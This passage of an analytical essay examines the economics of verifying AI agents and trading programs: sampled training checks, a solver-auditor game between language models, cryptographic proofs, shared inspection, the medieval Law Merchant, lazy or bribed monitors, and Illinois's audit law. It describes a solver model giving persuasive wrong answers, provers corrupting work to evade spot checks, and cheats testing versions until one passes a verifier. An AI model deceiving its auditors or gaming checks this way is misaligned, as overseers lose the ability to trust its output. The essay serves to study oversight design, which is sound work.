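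The scheme is meant only to make cheating unprofitable for someone who wants to save on training, and a saboteur may have other reasons to cheat. If a prover corrupts one stage in 1,000 and an honest panel checks 50, the prover has about a 97.5% chance of going undetected. Zhao and colleagues suggest watching for unusually large changes in the model but leave the details to later work. Weihang Cao and two co-authors have since developed an earlier version of the scheme into a fuller blockchain design, *SEDULity* (2025), which keeps the flags but not the panel of several verifiers.

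*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar dilemma when one language model checks another. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to have an answer examined. The solver is somewhat inclined to give persuasive but wrong answers, a tendency that the usual training methods can encourage. Under the paper's assumptions, there is again no pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, the share of bad answers depends on the auditor's rewards, and the rate of audits depends on the solver's.

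Suppose the auditor gains 1 for catching a bad answer, loses 0.1 for each audit and faces no further penalty for false alarms. The formulas then give 10% bad answers. Doubling the difference between the solver's reward for a good answer and its penalty for a bad one halves the number of audits but leaves the 10% unchanged. Harsher penalties therefore reduce auditing without improving the answers, at least once both models have adjusted.

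Agarwal and colleagues respond by changing the rewards repeatedly during training. They want the solver to answer well while the auditor seldom audits. This isn't an equilibrium under fixed rewards, but the models adapt gradually, so changing the rewards can keep them close to that state. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this reduced false answers on programming tests by up to 52%. The result is encouraging for a developer who trains both models, but it offers less to a marketplace where agents have different owners, since nobody there controls everyone's rewards.

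### Proofs that are cheap to check

Cryptography can lower k itself. The prover runs a computation and attaches a succinct proof, a short piece of data showing that it followed the program correctly. A verifier can check this proof far faster than it could repeat the computation, and forging a proof for a false result is practically impossible.

The theorem still applies in principle, because even a quick check costs something. But Jain and colleagues assume that most participants will make very small checks without payment. Zhao and colleagues say much the same of miners checking ordinary Bitcoin transactions, who would save almost nothing by skipping the checks. If a check costs 0.0001 instead of 0.1, an owner has little reason to write a program that skips it.

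Such proofs shift most of the computing from the verifiers to the prover. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* lists their overhead for machine learning as 1,000 times the original computation or more, in a table comparing verification methods. That figure is rough, and the technology has been improving for years. Jain and colleagues reported drastic gains in efficiency in 2016, although they still considered the proofs impractical for many purposes. At 1,000 times, a proof reduces total computing only if more than 1,000 verifiers would otherwise repeat the work. Checking a random sample takes much less computing when the aim is only to make cheating unprofitable.

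Making the prover pay also changes who can free ride. When buyers pay for inspection, each can hope that the others will deter cheats. A seller who has to supply a proof can't rely on other sellers' proofs, because buyers who can check easily will refuse to deal without one, so it pays for its own to win customers. This works only if honest deals are profitable enough to cover the expense, which may rule out small ones.

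A succinct proof certifies that a particular program, given particular inputs, produced a particular output. It doesn't show that the inputs were true or that the program was good. A proof of correct training, for example, is just as valid if somebody has tampered with the training data. Similarly, a proof that a seller's program output "deliver" doesn't show that the seller has any goods. In a program game, a proof could show that the partner's code outputs "cooperate" when given the inspector's code, but the inspector would still need to know that the same code will make the actual decision.

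## Sharing one inspection or delegating it

If ten buyers are about to deal with the same program, one of them can read its code and tell the other nine what it found. The group then gives up k once instead of ten times. But each buyer would rather leave the reading to somebody else, and if they all do, nobody reads the code.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) studied a game of this kind, in which one volunteer can benefit a whole group. Suppose each of n buyers gains b if at least one of them checks the program, and checking reduces a buyer's payoff by k, which is less than b. A buyer who expects nobody else to check does better to check, while one who expects somebody else to do it does better to wait. The better choice therefore depends on what the others do, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

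There is one equilibrium in which all the buyers act alike, each skipping the check with the same probability, p. A buyer who checks gets b − k for certain. A buyer who doesn't check gets b unless the other n − 1 buyers also skip it, which happens with probability p^(n−1). The two choices are worth the same when p^(n−1) = k/b, so p = (k/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody checks is p^n, which equals

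(k/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If k is half of b, two buyers each check half the time, and the chance that neither checks is 25%. With ten buyers, each checks about 7% of the time, and the chance that nobody checks rises to about 46%. In very large groups, that chance approaches 50%.

In this equilibrium, buyers gain nothing from sharing, because each averages b − k, the same as if it always checked for itself. If b is 1 and k is 0.5, ten buyers get a total of 5 on average. If they had agreed that one of them would check, their total would have been 9.5.

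In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, knowing that a program cheats spares a buyer a loss of 1, so b equals d, the share of programs that cheat. The table shows the chance that nobody checks a program when k is 0.1.

| Share of programs that cheat | 2 buyers | 10 buyers | 100 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 4% | 17% | 20% |
| **20%** | 25% | 46% | 50% |
| **11%** | 83% | 90% | 91% |
| **10% or less** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

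In the last row, no buyer gains enough from a check to carry it out alone, but ten buyers together would still gain from one if more than 1% of programs cheated.

Making the results public can even leave buyers worse off. Suppose each program deals with ten buyers and its owner decides whether it cheats. Cheating earns 3 per buyer if nobody checks and nothing if somebody does, while honesty earns 2, so owners are indifferent when the chance that nobody checks is two thirds. If buyers keep their findings to themselves, 10% of programs cheat in equilibrium and buyers average 1.7 per deal, as in the earlier mixture. If the findings are public, the formula gives 14.4% of programs cheating and an average of 1.61 per deal. Buyers make far fewer checks, but more programs have to cheat before any buyer is willing to check. These figures are calculated from the payoffs, not taken from published results.

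The ten buyers would do much better if they could commit one of them to reading a random 35% of programs, but they have no way to make anyone do it. Reading that share would make cheating less profitable than honesty, as in the earlier example of random inspection, and would cost 0.0035 per buyer for each program.

### People who want to be the volunteer

Some people volunteer gladly. In an experiment reported in *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), every member of a group except one received $10, and anyone could give up $1 or $4 so that the unlucky member got something too. Only the first volunteer paid. Players had 30 seconds to decide and could choose in advance to volunteer at the first or last possible moment. Someone who only wanted the unlucky member to get help had a reason to wait until the end, in case another player paid.

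Between 15% and 36% of the players volunteered at the first moment, depending on the cost and whether the experimenters would announce the payer's name. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that these players wanted to be the one who helped. Even when no one else could volunteer, about a fifth of players refused to give up $1 and about two fifths refused to give up $4.

If 15% of people want to be the volunteer, a group of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least one, which would be enough for a shared check. In the marketplace of 20 agents where each reads only for itself, seven have to read, but 15% of 20 is only three. A few willing people are therefore much more useful when they share their results. But the players in this experiment were helping an unlucky person, and the owners of trading programs may feel less generous towards other buyers.

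### Splitting the cost

Buyers who offer to check could split the cost of a single check. When k is half of b, this reduces the chance that nobody offers from 25% to 11% with two buyers, and from 46% to about 25% with ten. Splitting helps because a buyer who offers no longer risks paying the full cost when others would have paid too. Larger groups are still more likely than smaller ones to end up with no offers.

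Alternatively, ten buyers could each pledge a tenth of k, on the condition that nobody pays unless all ten pledge. A buyer who refuses then gets no information, so nobody can free ride. If k is 0.1, each pays 0.01, which is worthwhile if more than 1% of programs cheat. But one refusal stops the check, and the students in DeAngelo and Gee's experiment hardly ever reached unanimity, even in groups of four. If only nine pledges were required, each buyer could refuse and hope that the other nine would pledge.

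An association can collect the same 0.01 as a membership fee and give the results only to members. Nobody has to join, but the exclusion is hard to enforce because the result may be a single sentence, such as "this program cheats", which a member can easily pass on. Outsiders can also watch which programs the members refuse. If cheats can't tell members from outsiders, the association deters them from cheating outsiders too.

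Sharing an inspection reduces the problem of rare cheats but doesn't remove it. An association of a thousand members would gain from inspecting if more than 0.01% of programs cheated, provided it could keep those members and had no expenses beyond the check itself.

### Changed code and different partners

A shared result is useful only if it applies to the program that the next buyer meets. Buyers can check that the code is the same by comparing digital fingerprints, which takes almost no computing. But even a trivial change to the code produces a mismatch, as with CliqueBot's comparison of texts. If buyers accept altered versions, a seller can submit an honest program for inspection and add cheating code later. If they don't, somebody has to inspect every new version.

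How much this matters depends on how often sellers update their programs. If 100 buyers each make five deals with a version before the seller replaces it, one check covers 500 deals and costs 0.0002 per deal when k is 0.1. If the program changes before every deal, each check covers only one deal and buyers can't share it. Inspecting only the changed lines might reduce the work, although a single line can turn an honest program into a cheat.

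Inspections are also harder to share when a program reads its partners' code, because it can deliver to one buyer and cheat the next. If the volunteer simulates a deal between the program and itself, the result shows only how the program treats the volunteer. A program that cheats only buyers who never inspect would pass this test and then cheat the nine who relied on it. To help them, the volunteer has to establish how the program treats every partner that would cooperate with it, or test it against the code of each of the ten buyers. Reading the program's code or proving things about it therefore suits sharing better than simulation does.

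### The Law Merchant

Buyers can also leave the work to a specialist. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models one as a judge who settles disputes and keeps records but cannot force anybody to pay. The judge is based on and named after the Law Merchant, the commercial law of medieval European traders. The paper is one of the few that explicitly describe inspection as a public good. A trader who stays informed about cheats also deters them from cheating others. Only the current partner could notice that a trader hadn't checked, so later partners wouldn't punish the omission.

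Each trader in the model meets a new partner every round and knows nothing about deals they weren't part of, so in every equilibrium all traders cheat. Milgrom and colleagues show that honesty could last even without repeat meetings if everyone knew how their partners had behaved, because a cheat's next partner would punish the cheating. The obstacle to honesty is therefore the cost of getting that information.

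The Law Merchant supplies this information. Each round has six steps:

1. Before the deal, each trader can pay k to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment. Both traders learn who has asked.
2. The two traders deal with each other, honestly or not.
3. A trader who has asked can pay to appeal to the Law Merchant. A trader who hasn't asked cannot appeal.
4. The Law Merchant finds out what happened. If an honest trader has appealed against a cheat, the Law Merchant awards damages.
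5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses.
6. The Law Merchant records any refusal and reports it to everyone who asks about that trader later.

In the equilibrium that Milgrom and colleagues describe, traders with clean records always ask about their partner's record. If both have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment, both deal honestly. Otherwise both cheat, which in practice can mean not trading.

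Three conditions have to hold for this to last. The damages must cost the cheat at least as much as it gained by cheating, which is 1 with these payoffs. They must also at least cover the victim's cost of appealing, or victims won't report anything. Finally, they must cost the cheat less than losing all its future trade. If a deal in the next round is worth δ times as much as a deal now, a clean record is worth (2 − k)δ/(1 − δ), or 17.1 when k = 0.1 and δ = 0.9.

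If the damages are 3.5 and an appeal costs 0.5, the victim of a cheat ends up with 1.9, the same as after an honest deal. The table shows what a trader with a clean record can expect from each choice.

| | This deal | All later deals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask and deal honestly** | 1.9 | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| **Don't ask** | 0 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| **Ask, cheat and pay the damages** | −0.6 | 17.1 | 16.5 |
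| **Ask, cheat and refuse to pay** | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |

The system can work under much worse conditions. In one of the paper's examples, cheating brings in seven times as much as honest dealing, a query costs a third of the honest trader's profit, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half of what the cheat hands over is lost in transfer. Traders still stay honest if δ is at least 0.9.

### Why traders pay for the query

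Only traders who made a query can appeal, which prevents free riding. A trader who skips the query saves 0.1, but its partner can then cheat without fear of damages. Cheating someone who can't appeal is more profitable, so the partner needs no sense of duty to punish the trader for skipping. Milgrom and colleagues describe the principle as bundling a service that the trader wants with one that the community needs.

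The query fee also gives the Law Merchant an income when there are no disputes, unlike rewards for finding cheats. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so nobody pays for an appeal or damages. The only expense is k, and each trader averages 1.9 per deal when k is 0.1.

However, the Law Merchant relies on victims to recognise and report cheating, rather than inspecting anybody in advance. This works better for a buyer whose goods never arrive than for one who might not notice a fault for years.

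The system also works only if cheats cannot easily change their names. A cheat that can return under a new name with a clean record loses nothing by refusing to pay damages, and the third condition fails. Taking a new identity would have been hard for a medieval merchant, but a software agent's owner can start a new copy in seconds. A registry of agents would therefore have to tie each agent to an owner or require a deposit that the owner forfeits if the agent cheats.

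### Bribing the judge

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a Law Merchant who threatens to report an unpaid judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays a bribe. They find an equilibrium in which traders refuse. Everyone expects a trader who pays once to face new demands in every later round, until there is nothing left to gain from trading. An honest trader therefore prefers to sit out one round and keep its future deals. The Law Merchant loses that trader's fee and gets no bribe, so it gains nothing by making the threat.

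This requires traders to care more about the future than honest dealing alone does. With k = 0.1 and the payoffs used here, the paper's formula requires δ to be at least about 0.60. For honest dealing under an honest judge, about 0.35 is enough if appeals reduce payoffs only slightly.

A false clean record is harder to prevent. If the Law Merchant hid a trader's unpaid judgment, the trader could make 2.9 by cheating its next partner, and it could offer the Law Merchant part of that as a bribe. Unlike the honest trader facing extortion, this trader gains from the bribe. Milgrom and colleagues thought this kind of dishonesty would be the hardest to deter, and their model doesn't solve the problem.

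### Were there private judges?

The Champagne fairs, the main centre of international trade in Europe for much of the thirteenth century, inspired the model. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, object that the fairs had no private judges and that their public courts had real power. The counts of Champagne appointed officials called fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could appeal against the wardens' decisions to higher courts, including the Parlement de Paris after France took over the county in 1285. Towns and religious houses also ran courts.

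If courts can punish cheats by force, merchants have much less reason to pay for information about one another. Milgrom and colleagues had partly acknowledged this. They wrote that judges might be local officials, that the fairs locked up cheats caught there, and that merchants didn't have to make a query before each deal because the fairs admitted only those in good standing. They also thought later states saved traders the cost of queries by seizing the property of those who refused to pay.

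The objection is convincing as history. The fairs can't serve as evidence that long-distance trade managed without public courts. Edwards and Ogilvie present evidence that merchants used courts heavily, though they don't deny that reputation played a part.

The model's logic doesn't depend on the fairs. It still shows that a record-keeper who can't use force could make it worthwhile for each trader to inspect, provided that queries are visible, traders keep the same names and future trade is valuable. We would need other evidence to tell whether any real institution has worked this way.

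### Monitors who may invent their reports

The Law Merchant has no competitors and always tells the truth unless bribery is involved. In *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity*, Nakamura and Dieckmann (2016) modelled two competing monitors who may be too lazy to monitor players. Players can sometimes help a stranger at their own expense. Some always help, some never do, and the rest pay a monitor to tell them whether the stranger has a good reputation, and help only if the stranger does.

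A monitor decides how many interactions to watch, and watching costs it something. If it hasn't watched, it can invent a report at no cost by choosing at random, in proportion to players' reputations. When 90% of players have a good reputation, an invented report is good 90% of the time. The monitor receives the same fee whether or not it watches, so it earns more in the short run by watching nothing.

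Competition can prevent this. Clients compare how well they do with each monitor and show which one they would choose if both carried on as before. The less popular monitor then copies the more popular one before it loses its clients. Nakamura and Dieckmann call this voting by hands, in contrast to voting with one's feet by leaving. Reliable monitoring can develop even if neither monitor watches anything at first, but only if clients respond strongly to differences between the monitors and are slower to change their own behaviour. Enough players must also be clients from the start. In one example, the recipient of help gained ten times what the helper gave up, and all players who weren't clients began as defectors. Reliable monitoring developed when half of the population started as clients, but not when 30% did.

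Here too, cooperation lasts only if monitors excuse players who refuse to help cheats. Stern monitors also give a bad reputation to anyone who helps a cheat, while mild ones don't.

Stern monitoring is easier to establish than mild monitoring and wins if the two compete. But it requires more watching, almost constantly, and produces less cooperation because disagreements between monitors spread. If one monitor considers Ana good and the other considers her bad, Ben may help her on his monitor's advice and get a bad reputation with the other monitor. Anyone who then helps Ben runs the same risk. The kind of verifier that wins the most clients may therefore not be the best for the market.

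Clients in the model can compare their results accurately, but in practice this may be the hardest part of choosing a verifier. When cheats are rare, a buyer whose lazy verifier approves every program may well make 100 deals without meeting a cheat, and will then think the verifier did a perfect job. Buyers who pool their complaints would find out much sooner, and planted faults could reveal a lazy verifier without any victims. But somebody has to collect the complaints or plant the faults, and that work is another public good.

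### Who pays the verifier

If buyers pay, the verifier's income comes from the people a false report would hurt, but it is hard to get them to pay, since each can leave it to the others. If the seller pays, free riding is no longer a problem, because one seller's certificate is of no use to another. But every seller wants to pass, cheats most of all. If sellers can choose their verifier, cheats will go to the most lenient one and may keep it in business until buyers learn to distrust its certificates.

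A cheat gets 3 instead of nothing from every buyer who trusts its false certificate, so if 1,000 buyers trust one false certificate, the cheat could offer the verifier a bribe of up to 3,000 for it. A verifier interested only in income will accept if it expects to lose less than the bribe in future fees.

Suppose that the verifier makes a profit of 0.01 per buyer for each program and that a false certificate has a 50% chance of putting it out of business. If we ignore discounting, it refuses the largest bribe only if it would otherwise have certified more than 600 further programs for these buyers. The number of buyers makes no difference, because the bribe and the future fees both grow in proportion to it. Raising the profit to 0.05 per buyer lowers the threshold to 120 programs. Competition that reduces fees to almost nothing can therefore weaken a verifier's reason to be honest, even though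 it also lets clients switch to another verifier.

Liability is a more direct remedy. If a verifier has to compensate buyers for its mistakes, a false certificate costs it money even when it has no future business to lose. Repaying only the 1 that each victim lost would not be enough, because the cheat could still offer the verifier up to 3 per buyer. Compensation of 3 would leave victims as well off as an honest deal would have, and it would cancel out the largest bribe the cheat could offer. This assumes that victims can prove what happened and that the verifier can pay. These calculations also use the game's payoffs and have no published source.

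The marketplace owner could also pay for verification out of its fees, since buyers may leave if they keep getting cheated. The counts of Champagne had a similar reason to protect the people who traded at their fairs. When a French nobleman robbed moneychangers on their way to one of the fairs in 1148, the count demanded compensation for them because such attacks threatened to ruin his fairs.

An enforcer strong enough to make every trader behave can also rob them, and it may later acquire other interests. Under the French crown, officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the fair of Lagny in January 1297 and sold their goods to benefit the royal treasury. Tax revenue from the five other fairs fell by about 60%, from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute the decline mainly to royal policy, including war with Flanders and heavy demands on Italian merchants.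 Merchants could do little about such treatment except trade elsewhere.

### One verifier or several

Having one verifier often takes the least work, because a second would repeat the first one's work. A single registry is also more informative. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a merchant who cheated at a small fair could go back to Champagne with a clean record, which put smaller fairs at a disadvantage.

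But dependence on one verifier removes the competition that keeps Nakamura and Dieckmann's monitors honest. Nakamura and Dieckmann suspect that one monitor might end up with all the clients if clients actually moved between monitors instead of just showing a preference. At the Champagne fairs, merchants could often choose between the count's courts, town courts and church courts. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged fair judgments. One priory, which had jurisdiction over the town of Provins for only the first seven days of the town's autumn fair, had so many cases that it usually sat until midnight on the last day.

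A sole verifier's mistakes also affect everyone who relies on it at once. If ten buyers inspect a cheat independently and each has a one in five chance of missing it, the cheat will probably deceive about two of them. If all ten rely on one verifier with the same accuracy, the average is still two, but the cheat deceives either nobody or all ten. A cheat's owner who knows how the only verifier works can also test versions of the program in private until one passes.

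Two verifiers that each miss one cheat in five would together miss only one in 25 if their mistakes were unrelated. If they use the same method, they may miss the same cheats, in which case paying for the second would achieve nothing. To benefit from a second verifier, buyers therefore need to know how both reached their conclusions, which most buyers can't easily judge.

### Verification as public infrastructure

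In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the argument to the whole economy. They expect AI to make work very cheap to do, while checking it will remain expensive because it takes human time. Firms check too little because they keep what they save by using unchecked AI agents, while other people bear part of the harm if the agents go wrong.

Catalini and colleagues argue that markets also supply too little knowledge about how to check, such as records of rare failures, standard tests and registries of what happened after AI systems went into use. Every other firm could learn from one firm's failures, but that firm has a reason to keep its records secret to stay ahead of competitors. The largest collection is also the most useful, which favours a monopoly. They want governments to fund shared tests and data, require common formats for audits and incident reports,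 and pay independent researchers to look for faults in widely used systems.

The case for public funding is stronger for general knowledge than for individual inspections. A record of how agents have cheated remains useful after a seller updates its program, but a report on the old version may not. Inspection methods and records of cheating also help all buyers, even those who deal with different sellers.

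The prediction that checking will remain expensive is less certain. It is plausible where someone has to judge whether work serves a purpose that is hard to define. Checking whether a trading program will deliver what it promised is a narrower task, which software can sometimes do without taking anyone's time. Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on AI to check AI, because both may have the same blind spots. Their warning is a good reason to use methods that fail in different ways, but it doesn't apply to a formal proof that a simple program can verify.

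They also describe something closer to a certificate for trading partners. Payment systems for agents could carry receipts that other software can verify, showing that a program ran or that somebody approved or audited it. An agent could check the receipt before each deal with almost no effort. The receipt would be only as reliable as its issuer, and it would have to identify the version of the program about to make the decision.

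### Audits of AI developers

In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring independent audits of the largest AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it was the first state to do so, though California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for such developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move away from relying on developers' reports about themselves.

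Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law, SB 315, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and makes the audits compulsory a year later. Developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

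Compulsory audits stop developers from leaving the expense to one another. The law requires the auditor to be independent, but the developer still hires the auditor, so some conflict of interest remains. The penalties are also small for companies this large. Even $3 million is only 0.6% of the revenue at which the duty begins, so concern for its reputation may give a developer a stronger reason to comply.

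The rules could change before the first audits are due. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on July 23, 2026, would also require independent audits and set a single national standard. Shumaker warns in *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that such federal legislation could override state requirements.

These audits check developers, not trading partners. Two companies can build trading agents on the same audited model, and one can instruct its agent to deliver while the other instructs its agent to keep the goods. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. But an owner can make an agent cheat by rewriting its instructions, without changing the model. A buyer who wants to know whether a particular agent will deliver still has to inspect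 it or find somebody trustworthy who has.
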